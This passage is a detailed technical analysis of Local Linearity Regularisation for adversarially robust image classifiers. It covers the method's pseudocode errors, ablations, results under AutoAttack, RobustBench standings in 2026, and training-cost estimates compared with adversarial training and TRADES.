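Step 5 takes more computation than an ordinary weight update. Both penalties contain the input gradient ∇ℓ(x), so the update needs the derivative of that gradient with respect to the weights, which requires double backpropagation. The usual practice is to hold δ fixed during this update. This is justified for the linearity penalty if the search has found the true maximum, because small shifts of δ\* then have no first-order effect on γ. It is only an approximation for the slope penalty, because δ\* maximises the gap rather than the predicted change.

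### The most non-linear point and the point of highest loss

Adversarial training also searches within the radius, but for the perturbation with the highest loss. Sometimes the two searches have the same answer.

| Loss | Point of highest loss | Most non-linear point |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, 1 + 5δ | δ = 0.1 | None, as the gap is zero everywhere |
| Bowl, 1 + 50δ² | δ = 0.1 or −0.1 | δ = 0.1 or −0.1 |
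| Linear classifier, margin 2 | Margin lowered to 1 | Margin lowered to 1 |
| Linear classifier, margin −4 | Margin lowered to −5 | Margin raised to −3 |

For the confidently wrong classifier, the loss is largest on the side where the classifier moves further from the right answer, but the gap is largest on the side where it comes closer, because the logistic loss curves most sharply around a margin of zero.

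How training uses the point it finds matters more. Suppose the gradient predicts that a perturbation will raise the loss by 2, but the loss rises by only 0.1. In adversarial training, this low loss counts as success, even if the network has only bent its loss surface so that the attack lands in a dip. In LLR, the same perturbation has a linearity gap of 1.9 and a predicted change of 2, and with the CIFAR-10 weights the two penalties add up to 13.6. LLR therefore heavily penalises bending the surface to defeat a weak search, at least wherever the search for the gap detects the bend. This is probably the main reason LLR can work with fewer steps.

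In other cases LLR is closer to adversarial training than its objective suggests. When the loss at x + δ\* is higher than the gradient predicts, r is positive and the absolute value around it makes no difference. Writing p for the predicted change δ\*ᵀ∇ℓ(x), the settings for ImageNet at a radius of 4/255 (3 for the ordinary loss, λ = 3, μ = 6) give

3ℓ(x) + 3[ ℓ(x + δ\*) − ℓ(x) − p ] + 6|p| = 3ℓ(x + δ\*) − 3p + 6|p|

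The clean loss cancels. If p is positive, the right-hand side is 3[ ℓ(x + δ\*) + p ], which is three times the sum of the loss on a perturbed image and a penalty on the slope.

This helps answer a conference reviewer of the paper by Qin and colleagues, who asked why minimising an upper bound on the rise in loss should work better than minimising the rise itself, as adversarial training does. If the inner search were exact, there would be no obvious reason to prefer the bound. When the search is approximate, the bound has an advantage because it also penalises a loss far *below* its linear prediction, which adversarial training encourages.

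Another reviewer objected to the slope term. Proposition 4.1 bounds the loss at every perturbation within the radius, so it would be natural to penalise the largest predicted change, which depends only on the size of the input gradient. LLR instead penalises the predicted change at δ\*, the point of greatest non-linearity, and the reviewer found the logic unclear.

The objection is mathematically correct. On the ramp, the gap is zero everywhere, so the search has no gradient to follow and δ stays at its random start. The average predicted change there is 0.25, half of the worst case. The problem gets much worse with more inputs. If the loss were the earlier weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, a random start would typically change it by about 0.01, compared with 0.96 for the worst perturbation, so the slope penalty would miss almost all of the worst-case change.

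Cross-entropy makes such cases unlikely, because it curves in the directions in which the logits change. For a linear classifier with two classes, the most non-linear perturbation moves every coordinate to its limit, either all with the gradient's sign or all against it, so the predicted change at δ\* is also the largest possible. For deep networks, this is only an empirical tendency. Qin and colleagues cite Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' observation that the loss curves most in the direction of the input gradient.

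The more direct alternative is to penalise the input gradient. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) justify this penalty with robustness bounds for individual images, which they derive from local gradient information. They also found a way to avoid double backpropagation during training, and report that the penalty is competitive with adversarial training.

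### Correcting the published algorithm

The paper's pseudocode needs two corrections. The inner search subtracts the gradient step from δ when it should add it, so the gap shrinks instead of growing. With small steps, a literal implementation would move δ towards zero, where both penalties vanish, and LLR would turn into ordinary training. DeepMind's patent on the method, Qin, Gowal and colleagues (2022), *Training More Secure Neural Networks by Using Local Linearity Regularization*, repeats the minus sign. The paper's loop counter also runs from 0 to M, which gives one step more than the stated M.

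A more serious ambiguity is whether each image has its own perturbation or the whole batch shares one. The pseudocode averages the gradient of the gap over the batch before updating δ. If δ holds a separate perturbation for each image, the averaging only rescales each image's gradient. This makes practically no difference to an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts for the gradient's scale. But the patent describes a single "maximally non-linear perturbation for the batch", with as many values as one training input, which would be a different and weaker method.

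For instance, suppose one image's loss has the kink from the earlier comparison, 1 + 10 · max(0, δ − 0.05), and another's is the same function reflected about δ = 0, so it rises only when δ is below −0.05. Each image has a γ of 0.5, and so does the average. A shared perturbation can reach only one of the two kinks, so the largest average gap it can produce is 0.25. In a batch of 256 images with different contents, a shared perturbation could miss much more of the average γ.

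The LLR objective takes the maximum for each image before averaging over the data, which suggests that each image has its own perturbation. A reimplementation should also perturb each image separately.

### Softplus in place of ReLU

Qin and colleagues replace the ReLU activation with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the unit's input. Softplus is nearly the same as ReLU far from zero. At z = 5 it gives 5.007, and at z = −5 it gives 0.007. Near zero it bends gradually, whereas ReLU has a kink. They say they made the change because the regulariser requires a smooth loss. A ReLU network has no input gradient at its kinks, and Proposition 4.1 assumes that the loss is differentiable.

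Softplus also has a practical advantage over ReLU in double backpropagation. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so that slope's derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. When the optimiser calculates how a weight change would affect the input gradient, it therefore misses the effect of units switching on or off. The slope of softplus rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the calculation includes these changes.

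Softplus can improve robustness without any regulariser. With the larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks, Qin and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with softplus raised the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training under their strongest attack from 46.89% to 49.79%. With TRADES it made almost no difference (50.84% with ReLU and 50.53% with softplus). A fair test of LLR therefore has to use softplus in the competing networks too, as theirs does. They did not train an LLR network with ReLU, so it is unclear how much of LLR's robustness depends on softplus.

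Srinivas (2022) later extended this idea by building low-curvature networks from smoother components, including centered-softplus, a more stable variant of softplus. This moves part of the regularisation into the architecture.

### Batch statistics from the clean images

The networks in these experiments use batch normalisation, which at each layer subtracts the mean of the signals in the current batch and divides by their standard deviation. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. This is a problem for LLR because it compares the loss at x with the loss at x + δ, and both losses must come from the same function.

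If a unit receives signals of 1 and 3 from a batch of two images, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised signals are −1 and 1. Suppose a perturbation then raises both signals by 0.5. If the layer uses the statistics of the perturbed batch, the mean becomes 2.5 and the normalised signals are still −1 and 1. If it keeps the clean statistics, they become −0.5 and 1.5. A linear prediction made with the clean statistics would be exactly right if the layer keeps those statistics and off by 0.5 if it recomputes them. That error comes from the change in statistics, not from curvature in the network.

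Qin and colleagues avoid this false gap by computing the batch normalisation statistics on the clean images and using them for the clean loss, the input gradient and the perturbed loss. Srinivas aims for low curvature throughout the network, and so limits the Lipschitz constant of the batch normalisation layer itself.

### Radius, weights and step counts

Qin and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 16/255 |
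|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide-ResNet-28-8 and 40-8 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 |
| Weight on the ordinary loss | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| λ (linearity gap) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| μ (predicted change) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Inner steps | 10 and 15 | 2 | 10 |
| Batch size | 256 | 512 | 512 |
| Length of training, in epochs | 110 | 100 | 55 |
| Epochs over which the radius grows | 15 | 20 | 90 |

The radius starts at zero and grows to its full value. The paper gives no reason for this, but a smaller radius weakens the penalties. At half the final radius, the largest predicted change is half as big, and on a smooth loss γ is roughly a quarter as big. The network can therefore learn to classify before the penalties reach full strength. This probably matters for the theory too, because a small γ restricts the slope tightly only when the network already gives the correct class a high probability.

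In the printed schedule for the largest radius, 16/255, the radius grows over 90 epochs, but training stops after 55. If the radius grows at a constant rate, it reaches only about 9.8/255. Either one of the numbers is a misprint, or the published results at 16/255 come from a network that never trained at that radius.

Qin and colleagues chose λ and μ in a hyperparameter sweep but did not report how accuracy varied across it. A conference reviewer complained that the paper did not explain the choice. Only the proportions are easy to interpret. Relative to the ordinary loss, CIFAR-10 training gives the linearity gap a weight of 2 and the predicted change a weight of 1.5. For ImageNet, the weights are 1 for the linearity gap and 2 or 3 for the predicted change. The ImageNet networks therefore rely more on the penalty on the predicted change.

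LLR is known for needing few inner steps because it used two on ImageNet at 4/255. On CIFAR-10 it used 10 or 15, more than the seven that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training.

The steps are also large relative to the range each coordinate can move in. In all three settings, the inner search uses Adam with a step size of 0.1. The first step of standard Adam moves nearly every coordinate by the full step size, in the direction of the gradient's sign. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as a radius of 8/255 implies, the allowed interval for each coordinate is 0.063 wide, so a step of 0.1 takes a coordinate from anywhere in the interval to one of its ends. The first inner step is in effect FGSM applied to the linearity gap instead of the loss, and any later steps determine which coordinates switch to the opposite end.

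That first step alone is not enough. Qin and colleagues trained the smaller CIFAR-10 network without the slope penalty (μ = 0). Its accuracy under their strongest attack was 1.60% with one inner step, 44.50% with two, and 49.38% in the fully trained version, which presumably used the usual ten. Clean accuracy fell across the same three versions, from 93.03% to 90.46% to 84.75%. A one-step search most likely misses so much of the non-linearity that the linearity penalty hardly constrains the network, which then behaves much like an ordinary one.

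### Removing the slope penalty

To test whether penalising γ alone is enough, as their Gauss–Newton bounds suggest, Qin and colleagues set μ to zero:

| Dataset | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, untargeted attack | Result of a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | γ only | 84.75% | 50.42% | 49.38% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | γ and slope | 86.83% | 52.99% | 51.13% accuracy |
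| ImageNet, 4/255 | γ only | 71.40% | 41.30% | 1.90% attack success |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | γ and slope | 72.70% | 47.00% | 0.40% attack success |

The targeted attack on CIFAR-10 tries every wrong class in turn, and the table gives the share of images still classified correctly after all these attempts. On ImageNet the attacker picks one wrong class at random, and the table gives the share of attempts that make the classifier predict that class.

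Removing the slope penalty lowers accuracy by 1.75 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 test used all 10,000 test images, but the ImageNet test used only 1,000, so each ImageNet accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Both differences are about 2.5 times the standard error expected for two independent samples of those sizes, so they are probably real. However, Qin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which would show how much accuracy varies from run to run.

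Removing the slope penalty also lowered clean accuracy on both datasets. If the penalty only added more regularisation of the same kind, we would expect clean accuracy to rise without it. The fall suggests that the penalty does something that γ doesn't do by itself.

The loss may be greater on ImageNet because the probability of the correct class tends to be lower with 1,000 classes than with ten. According to the cross-entropy bound, the slope that a given γ allows is inversely proportional to the square root of that probability. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the same γ allows a slope about 1.7 times as steep. The ImageNet search also had only two steps, so it may have underestimated γ more often, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

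It also doesn't show how much γ contributes, because Qin and colleagues didn't run the opposite test, which keeps the slope penalty and sets λ to zero. That comparison would be valuable because Finlay and Oberman penalise the input gradient without a separate linearity term and still report robustness competitive with adversarial training.

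## Robustness under strong attacks

Qin and colleagues tested LLR in 2019 using attacks whose searches were hundreds of times longer than any used in training. The attacks maximise the logit of a wrong class minus that of the correct class, a difference that turns positive once the wrong class overtakes the correct one. Qin and colleagues found that this lowered adversarial accuracy further than maximising cross-entropy did. They ran three versions of the attack. The *untargeted* version uses whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, so the class may change during the search. The other two are the targeted attacks from their test of the slope penalty. The *multi-targeted* attack tries every wrong class in turn, and the *random-targeted* attack picks one at random and succeeds only if the network predicts that class.

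Each search ran the Adam optimiser for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting perturbations, so the untargeted attack took 4,000 steps per image. The multi-targeted attack on CIFAR-10 took 36,000 steps per image because it ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes.

The multi-targeted attack is stronger because an untargeted search can get stuck on a class that cannot overtake the correct one. Suppose the score for "cat", the correct class, is 2 above "dog" and 3 above "lorry", and perturbations within the radius can cut the lead over "dog" by at most 1.8 and the lead over "lorry" by up to 3.2. An untargeted search starts by raising "dog", the nearest rival, and may get stuck with "cat" still 0.2 ahead. A search aimed at "lorry" from the start would succeed.

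### Results on CIFAR-10

Besides adversarial training, the main competitor was TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. It minimises

average over (x, y) of [ ℓ(x) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the clean image, p(x + δ) is the list for the perturbed image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ. The correct label appears only in the first term. The weight β therefore sets how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for stable predictions. TRADES and LLR both keep the clean loss and add a penalty, but TRADES penalises the change in the network's output directly, while LLR penalises two quantities that together bound the change in loss.

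Qin and colleagues trained the same networks with all three methods themselves, using softplus activations, and attacked all 10,000 test images at a radius of 8/255. The weak attack in the table takes 20 gradient-sign steps, which was a common test at the time.

| Network | Training method | Clean | Weak attack | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-8 | Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
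| Wide-ResNet-28-8 | TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-8 | LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| Wide-ResNet-40-8 | Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| Wide-ResNet-40-8 | TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Wide-ResNet-40-8 | LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weak and untargeted attacks but last under the multi-targeted one, where LLR is about two percentage points ahead of TRADES. With 10,000 images, the standard error of each figure is about half a point, so LLR's lead is probably not due to chance. However, each result comes from a single training run.

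LLR's lead over the best TRADES network of the time is much smaller. The network Zhang and colleagues published, a Wide-ResNet-34-10, had 84.91% clean accuracy and kept 52.58% under the same multi-targeted attack. LLR kept 52.81%, a difference of 23 images in 10,000, which is effectively a tie. Qin and colleagues describe LLR as matching the state of the art on CIFAR-10.

They also emphasise that LLR loses little accuracy as the attack gets stronger. For the smaller network, accuracy fell by 2.18 percentage points from the weakest attack setting to the strongest with LLR, and by 5.64 with adversarial training. They suggest that some gradient obfuscation may remain in the adversarially trained network. On a perfectly linear loss surface, a single step would find the worst perturbation, so a longer search would gain nothing.

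This explanation is reasonable, but two results from the same experiments don't fit it well. TRADES has no linearity penalty, yet its accuracy falls by only about one point between the untargeted and multi-targeted attacks, half as much as LLR's. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published, which Qin and colleagues also tested, falls by only 1.38 points, from 45.92% to 44.54%. So adversarial training doesn't always produce the large drop, and a method can avoid it without targeting linearity.

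### ImageNet at two radii

For ImageNet, Qin and colleagues used a ResNet-152 and the first 1,000 test images. They compared LLR with adversarial training and with feature denoising, which combines adversarial training with extra layers meant to clean up the network's internal features. They also tried TRADES but couldn't get competitive results with it. They trained the competing networks themselves at 4/255 and used published ones at 16/255.

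| Radius | Training method | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success of random-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | Feature denoising | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | Feature denoising | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
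| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

This is LLR's best result at the smaller radius. LLR beats adversarial training by 7.3 points, with two inner steps instead of thirty. The difference is more than three times its standard error, even with only 1,000 images. Part of the difference comes from LLR's higher clean accuracy. Under attack, the LLR network still correctly classified about 65% of the images it had classified correctly before, compared with 57% for the adversarially trained network.

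The weak point of the ImageNet evaluation is that it omits the multi-targeted attack, which changed the ranking of the methods on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues left it out because it would have to search for each of 999 wrong classes, which they say could take several days even on 50 graphics cards. The attack would probably have lowered the ImageNet figures too, but the published results don't show by how much for each method.

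The random-targeted attack is no substitute for the untargeted one, because making a network predict a randomly chosen class is much harder than making it predict any wrong class. A small perturbation may be enough to make a network mistake one breed of dog for a similar breed, while making it predict "washer" may take a large one. At 4/255, LLR's network almost never predicted the randomly chosen class, but it misclassified 53% of the images under the untargeted attack.

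At a perturbation radius of 16/255, no method was robust, and LLR also lost much of its clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues suspect that this radius is too large. In their examples, the attack removed the kerb beside a bobsled and drew faint parts of other objects onto the white background. A perturbation that visibly alters the scene does not fit the usual idea of an adversarial example, and it is debatable whether the network should still give the original answer.

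That may explain why all three methods failed under the untargeted attack, but not why LLR's clean accuracy was 13 to 16 points below the others'. LLR's penalties are a likelier cause of the lower accuracy. Raising the radius from 4/255 to 16/255 makes the linearity gap about sixteen times as large on a smooth loss, and the predicted change four times as large. The network can reduce these penalties by making its predictions flatter, but it then classifies less well. The misprint or flaw in the training schedule, which would have stopped the radius at about 9.8/255, makes the result even harder to interpret.

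### Training with one or two steps

The most direct test of whether LLR achieves its purpose is to shorten the inner search until adversarial training fails. Qin and colleagues trained four Wide-ResNet-28-8 networks on CIFAR-10 with one or two search steps. For the LLR networks, they penalised only the linearity gap and omitted the slope term.

| Training method | Inner steps | Clean | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
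|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LLR | 1 | 93.03% | 1.80% | 1.60% |
| LLR | 2 | 90.46% | 46.47% | 44.50% |

When both methods used two steps, the loss surface around one test image, a deer, was jagged after adversarial training and smooth after LLR. The perturbations that fooled the adversarially trained network looked like random noise, which Qin and colleagues regard as a common sign of gradient obfuscation. On the test set, two-step LLR gave values of γ similar to those from twenty-step adversarial training.

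However, the zero understates what two-step adversarial training can do, because with a well-chosen step size it need not collapse. The four-step network from the earlier experiment on γ is a better comparison, with 87.70% clean and 45.91% adversarial accuracy. On these figures, LLR is nearly as robust with half as many steps, and its clean accuracy is almost three points higher. The networks differ slightly in width. An LLR step also takes more computation than an ordinary training step, so LLR reduces computation by less than half.

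### AutoAttack

The designers of a defence usually choose the attack that tests it, and a poor choice makes the defence look better than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses this problem with AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail.

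1. **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The first step size is twice the radius. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after 22 steps, then after 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled since a check that left the step size alone. After halving, it resumes from the best perturbation so far.
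2. **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. **FAB** looks for the *smallest* perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. At each step it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface. It also tries nine target classes.
4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients at all. It searches at random, relying only on the network's outputs, for up to 5,000 queries.

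DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". Its untargeted form is

DLR = −(correct logit − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and −1, the DLR loss is −1/3. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves it at −1/3, but the cross-entropy falls from 0.35 to about 0.00005, and its derivatives with respect to the logits become close to zero. A network can therefore weaken an attack that uses cross-entropy by scaling up its logits, without changing any predictions, but this doesn't weaken an attack that uses DLR. The targeted form of DLR replaces the highest wrong logit with the target's and slightly changes the denominator.

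The table shows the accuracy of some CIFAR-10 networks under each part of the attack. The attack radius was 0.031 (about 7.9/255) for TRADES and the last two networks, and 8/255 for the others.

| Network | Originally reported | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
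| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, stopped early (Rice and colleagues) | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The last two defences show why it is useful to combine different attacks. The level-set network has such large logits that cross-entropy attacks hardly work on it, but the other three attacks do. FAB fails completely against the k-winners-take-all network, but random search, which uses no gradients, finds perturbations that make the network misclassify most of the inputs it had classified correctly.

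Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic networks and measured lower adversarial accuracy than reported for all but one. The accuracy was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for 8. The exception was LLR's Wide-ResNet-40-8, with 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack and 52.81% reported, a difference of three images.

This is good evidence that the original CIFAR-10 figure was close to the true one. It was close mostly because the original evaluation was thorough. Qin and colleagues ran 36,000 gradient steps on each image, while AutoAttack runs about 1,900, plus the 5,000 queries of Square Attack. In the same comparison, TRADES scored 0.24 points higher than LLR at a slightly smaller radius, and ordinary adversarial training with early stopping scored 0.58 points higher on a wider network.

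The results are also evidence against hidden gradient obfuscation in LLR. If LLR's gradients were misleading, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, should have done well compared with the gradient attacks, as it did on k-winners-take-all. Instead, it was the weakest of the four attacks by more than four points.

Croce and Hein's results give less support to the claim that LLR loses unusually little accuracy under stronger attacks. When they switched from an untargeted DLR attack to the targeted one, the LLR network's accuracy fell by an ordinary amount, 2.61 points, compared with 0.94 for TRADES and 1.75 for Mądry and colleagues' network.

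AutoAttack also misses some adversarial examples. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents an algorithm that builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack that breaks the most additional images per step. These ensembles improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences, but by no more than 0.09 points for any of the ten top-ranked CIFAR-10 networks tested. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the limit of what current attacks can find on networks of this kind.

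### The benchmarks in 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues based a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on AutoAttack. They accept only defences that generally have non-zero input gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when they classify, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. The leaderboard also records any stronger attack found against a particular network, and ranks networks by their lowest accuracy under attack.

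LLR is 69th of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench list as of April 2026. The top network, a Wide-ResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 93.68% clean and 73.71% adversarial accuracy, which are 7.4 and 20.9 points higher than LLR's. A modified version of this network is second, with 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. *VanillaBench* ranks the modified version first, using its score of 75.28% under standard AutoAttack.

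*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a still higher figure, 76.63%, but outside the leaderboard's rules. The network is randomised and never trains on adversarial examples. The attack was a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, which averages 20 gradients at each step to cancel the noise, so the score is not directly comparable with those of deterministic networks.

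Most of the progress since LLR has come from more training images, and most of those are synthetic. These RobustBench entries show the effect of data and of network size:

| Network | Extra training images | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-70-16 | None | 57.14% |
| Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 64.20% |
| Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 66.10% |
| Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic, from a better image generator | 70.69% |
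| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 63.38% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 58.50% |

For the same network, extra images improve the result by up to 13.6 points. Their quality matters as well as their number, since 50 million images from the better generator gave better results than 100 million from an earlier one. The comparison is imperfect because the entries come from different papers, which also changed other details of training.

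Larger networks also do better, but apparently only when there are enough images. In the three results with 100 million images, all from one paper, the largest network scores 7.6 points higher than the smallest. Without extra images, the same Wide-ResNet-70-16 is only 0.3 points ahead of a Wide-ResNet-34-20, which is also a large network. The best result on the list without added data is 58.09%, about five points above LLR. A much smaller ResNet-18, also without added data, has reached 52.48%, nearly the same as LLR's Wide-ResNet-40-8.

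All this takes a great deal of computation. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best networks are often very large and come from industrial laboratories. Bartoldson and colleagues derived scaling laws for model size, dataset size and synthetic data quality, and found that earlier leading methods used more computation than they needed to reach their level of robustness.

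Changes to the loss function have improved robustness much less. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 three times with a new smooth adversarial loss and reached an average accuracy of 55.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.19% for a well-tuned TRADES. None of the ten leading RobustBench entries is described as using a penalty on linearity, curvature or the input gradient, and the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ranks 87th. The list has no LLR network trained on synthetic images, so we can't tell from it whether adding a linearity penalty to current training methods would improve robustness.

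LLR's robustness on ImageNet is harder to judge, because Croce and Hein didn't test an LLR network on it. They did test an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell from 32.0% under an untargeted attack to 27.7% under a targeted one. A similar fall would take LLR from 47.0% to about 43%, which would still have been a remarkable score for 2019. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) presented 38.61% under AutoAttack as a new record at the same radius, presumably without counting LLR's figure.

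Researchers have since trained networks that are much more robust than LLR's. The best ImageNet networks reached about 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2024. The 30 robust ImageNet networks in Bunzel's survey average 73.12% clean and 46.69% adversarial accuracy, almost the same as Qin and colleagues reported for LLR under their weaker test.

Newer architectures account for part of the gain. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein) developed a training scheme that works for both modern convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. In *EasyRobust*'s tests (2025), a small vision transformer scored 4.3 points higher under AutoAttack than a ResNet-50 of similar size, while VGG13, a much older convolutional design, scored only 23.08%.

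## Training time and cheaper penalties

Qin and colleagues proposed LLR largely to make robust training faster, but their only evidence that it does is one timing comparison. On ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, using 128 Google TPUv3 cores, LLR took 7 hours for 110 epochs and adversarial training took 36 hours. (Their list of settings gives 100 epochs for LLR, which would barely change the ratio.) LLR was about five times as fast, although it used one-fifteenth as many inner steps (2 against 30).

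### Why fifteen times fewer steps saved a factor of five

The main reason is that double backpropagation makes each weight update more expensive in LLR. A network with a single weight w shows what that involves. Let its output be wx and its loss ½(wx − y)². The input gradient is w(wx − y): the forward pass computes the error wx − y, and the backward pass multiplies it by w. To penalise this gradient, the optimiser needs its derivative with respect to w, which is

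(wx − y) + wx

The first part arises because w appears in the backward pass, and the second because w also appears in the forward pass. The optimiser therefore has to differentiate through both passes and keep the intermediate results of the backward pass in memory, whereas an ordinary update differentiates only through the forward pass.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) counts 2 passes (forward or backward) per batch for ordinary training, 5 for training with an input-gradient penalty, and 8 for adversarial training with three PGD steps. The measured times were 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds per batch, almost exactly proportional to the number of passes. Of the five passes used with the input-gradient penalty, two compute the loss and its input gradient, and the other three differentiate through both.

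The following estimate for LLR uses the same accounting and assumes that the search computes the clean input gradient once and reuses it.

| Part of one training step | LLR with M inner steps | Adversarial training with N inner steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss and input gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Inner search | 2M | 2N |
| Loss at the final perturbed image | 1 | 1 |
| Weight update | 4 | 1 |
| Total passes | 2M + 7 | 2N + 2 |

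Two-step LLR takes an estimated 11 passes and thirty-step adversarial training takes 62, a ratio of 5.6. The measured ratio was 5.1. If the code ran one extra inner step, as the published pseudocode does, LLR would take an estimated 13 passes and the ratio would be 4.8. The search in LLR takes a fifteenth as many passes as in adversarial training (4 against 60), but the remaining work takes 7 passes in LLR and 2 in adversarial training.

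On this estimate, LLR takes as long as adversarial training with two or three more inner steps, so it saves time only if it replaces a search at least three steps longer than its own. It easily meets this condition on ImageNet when the alternative takes 30 steps. But the training recipe that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues treat as the state of the art for ImageNet in 2024 uses only three PGD steps, or 8 passes, so even two-step LLR would be slower.

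The fivefold figure doesn't hold on CIFAR-10 either. Qin and colleagues' best networks there used 10 and 15 inner steps, or about 27 and 37 passes, while the seven-step adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues takes 16. Two-step LLR takes 11 passes, but four-step adversarial training takes 10 and was slightly more robust in Qin and colleagues' own experiments. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise say that LLR and adversarial training with PGD require comparable amounts of computation.

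### A tuned two-step baseline

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also challenged the comparison most favourable to LLR, in which two-step adversarial training had no robustness and two-step LLR kept 44.50% accuracy. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a much smaller network, on CIFAR-10 with two PGD steps, and its adversarial accuracy averaged 48.43% over five runs at a radius of 8/255.

They suggest several reasons why their version worked:

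- Their learning rate rises and then falls over a short run of 30 epochs, which may act like stopping early, before a collapse.
- They move each pixel by half the radius per step, in the direction of the gradient's sign, whereas Qin and colleagues used Adam.
- They start the search at the clean image. With a random start and the same step size, accuracy fell to 45.06%, and doubling the step size brought it back to 48.07%.

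The choice of step size makes sense. Two steps of half the radius are just enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from the clean image, but may fall short from a random start on the opposite side.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledge that the two accuracies are not directly comparable because the attacks differ. Their evaluation used PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts on 1,000 test images, while the LLR figure comes from an attack that tried every wrong class. They still consider the difference significant, because the two kinds of attack gave accuracies only about one point apart on a public test of Mądry and colleagues' network.

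That argument is weaker than it looks. One of Qin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks lost more than five points when the attack changed from an untargeted one to one that tries every class. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results suggest a fairer adjustment, since two of their single-step networks lost 2.3 and 3.0 points when the attack changed from PGD to AutoAttack. A similar loss would leave the two-step baseline at about 45% to 46%. That is only a point or so above LLR, too small a difference to be conclusive with 1,000 test images.

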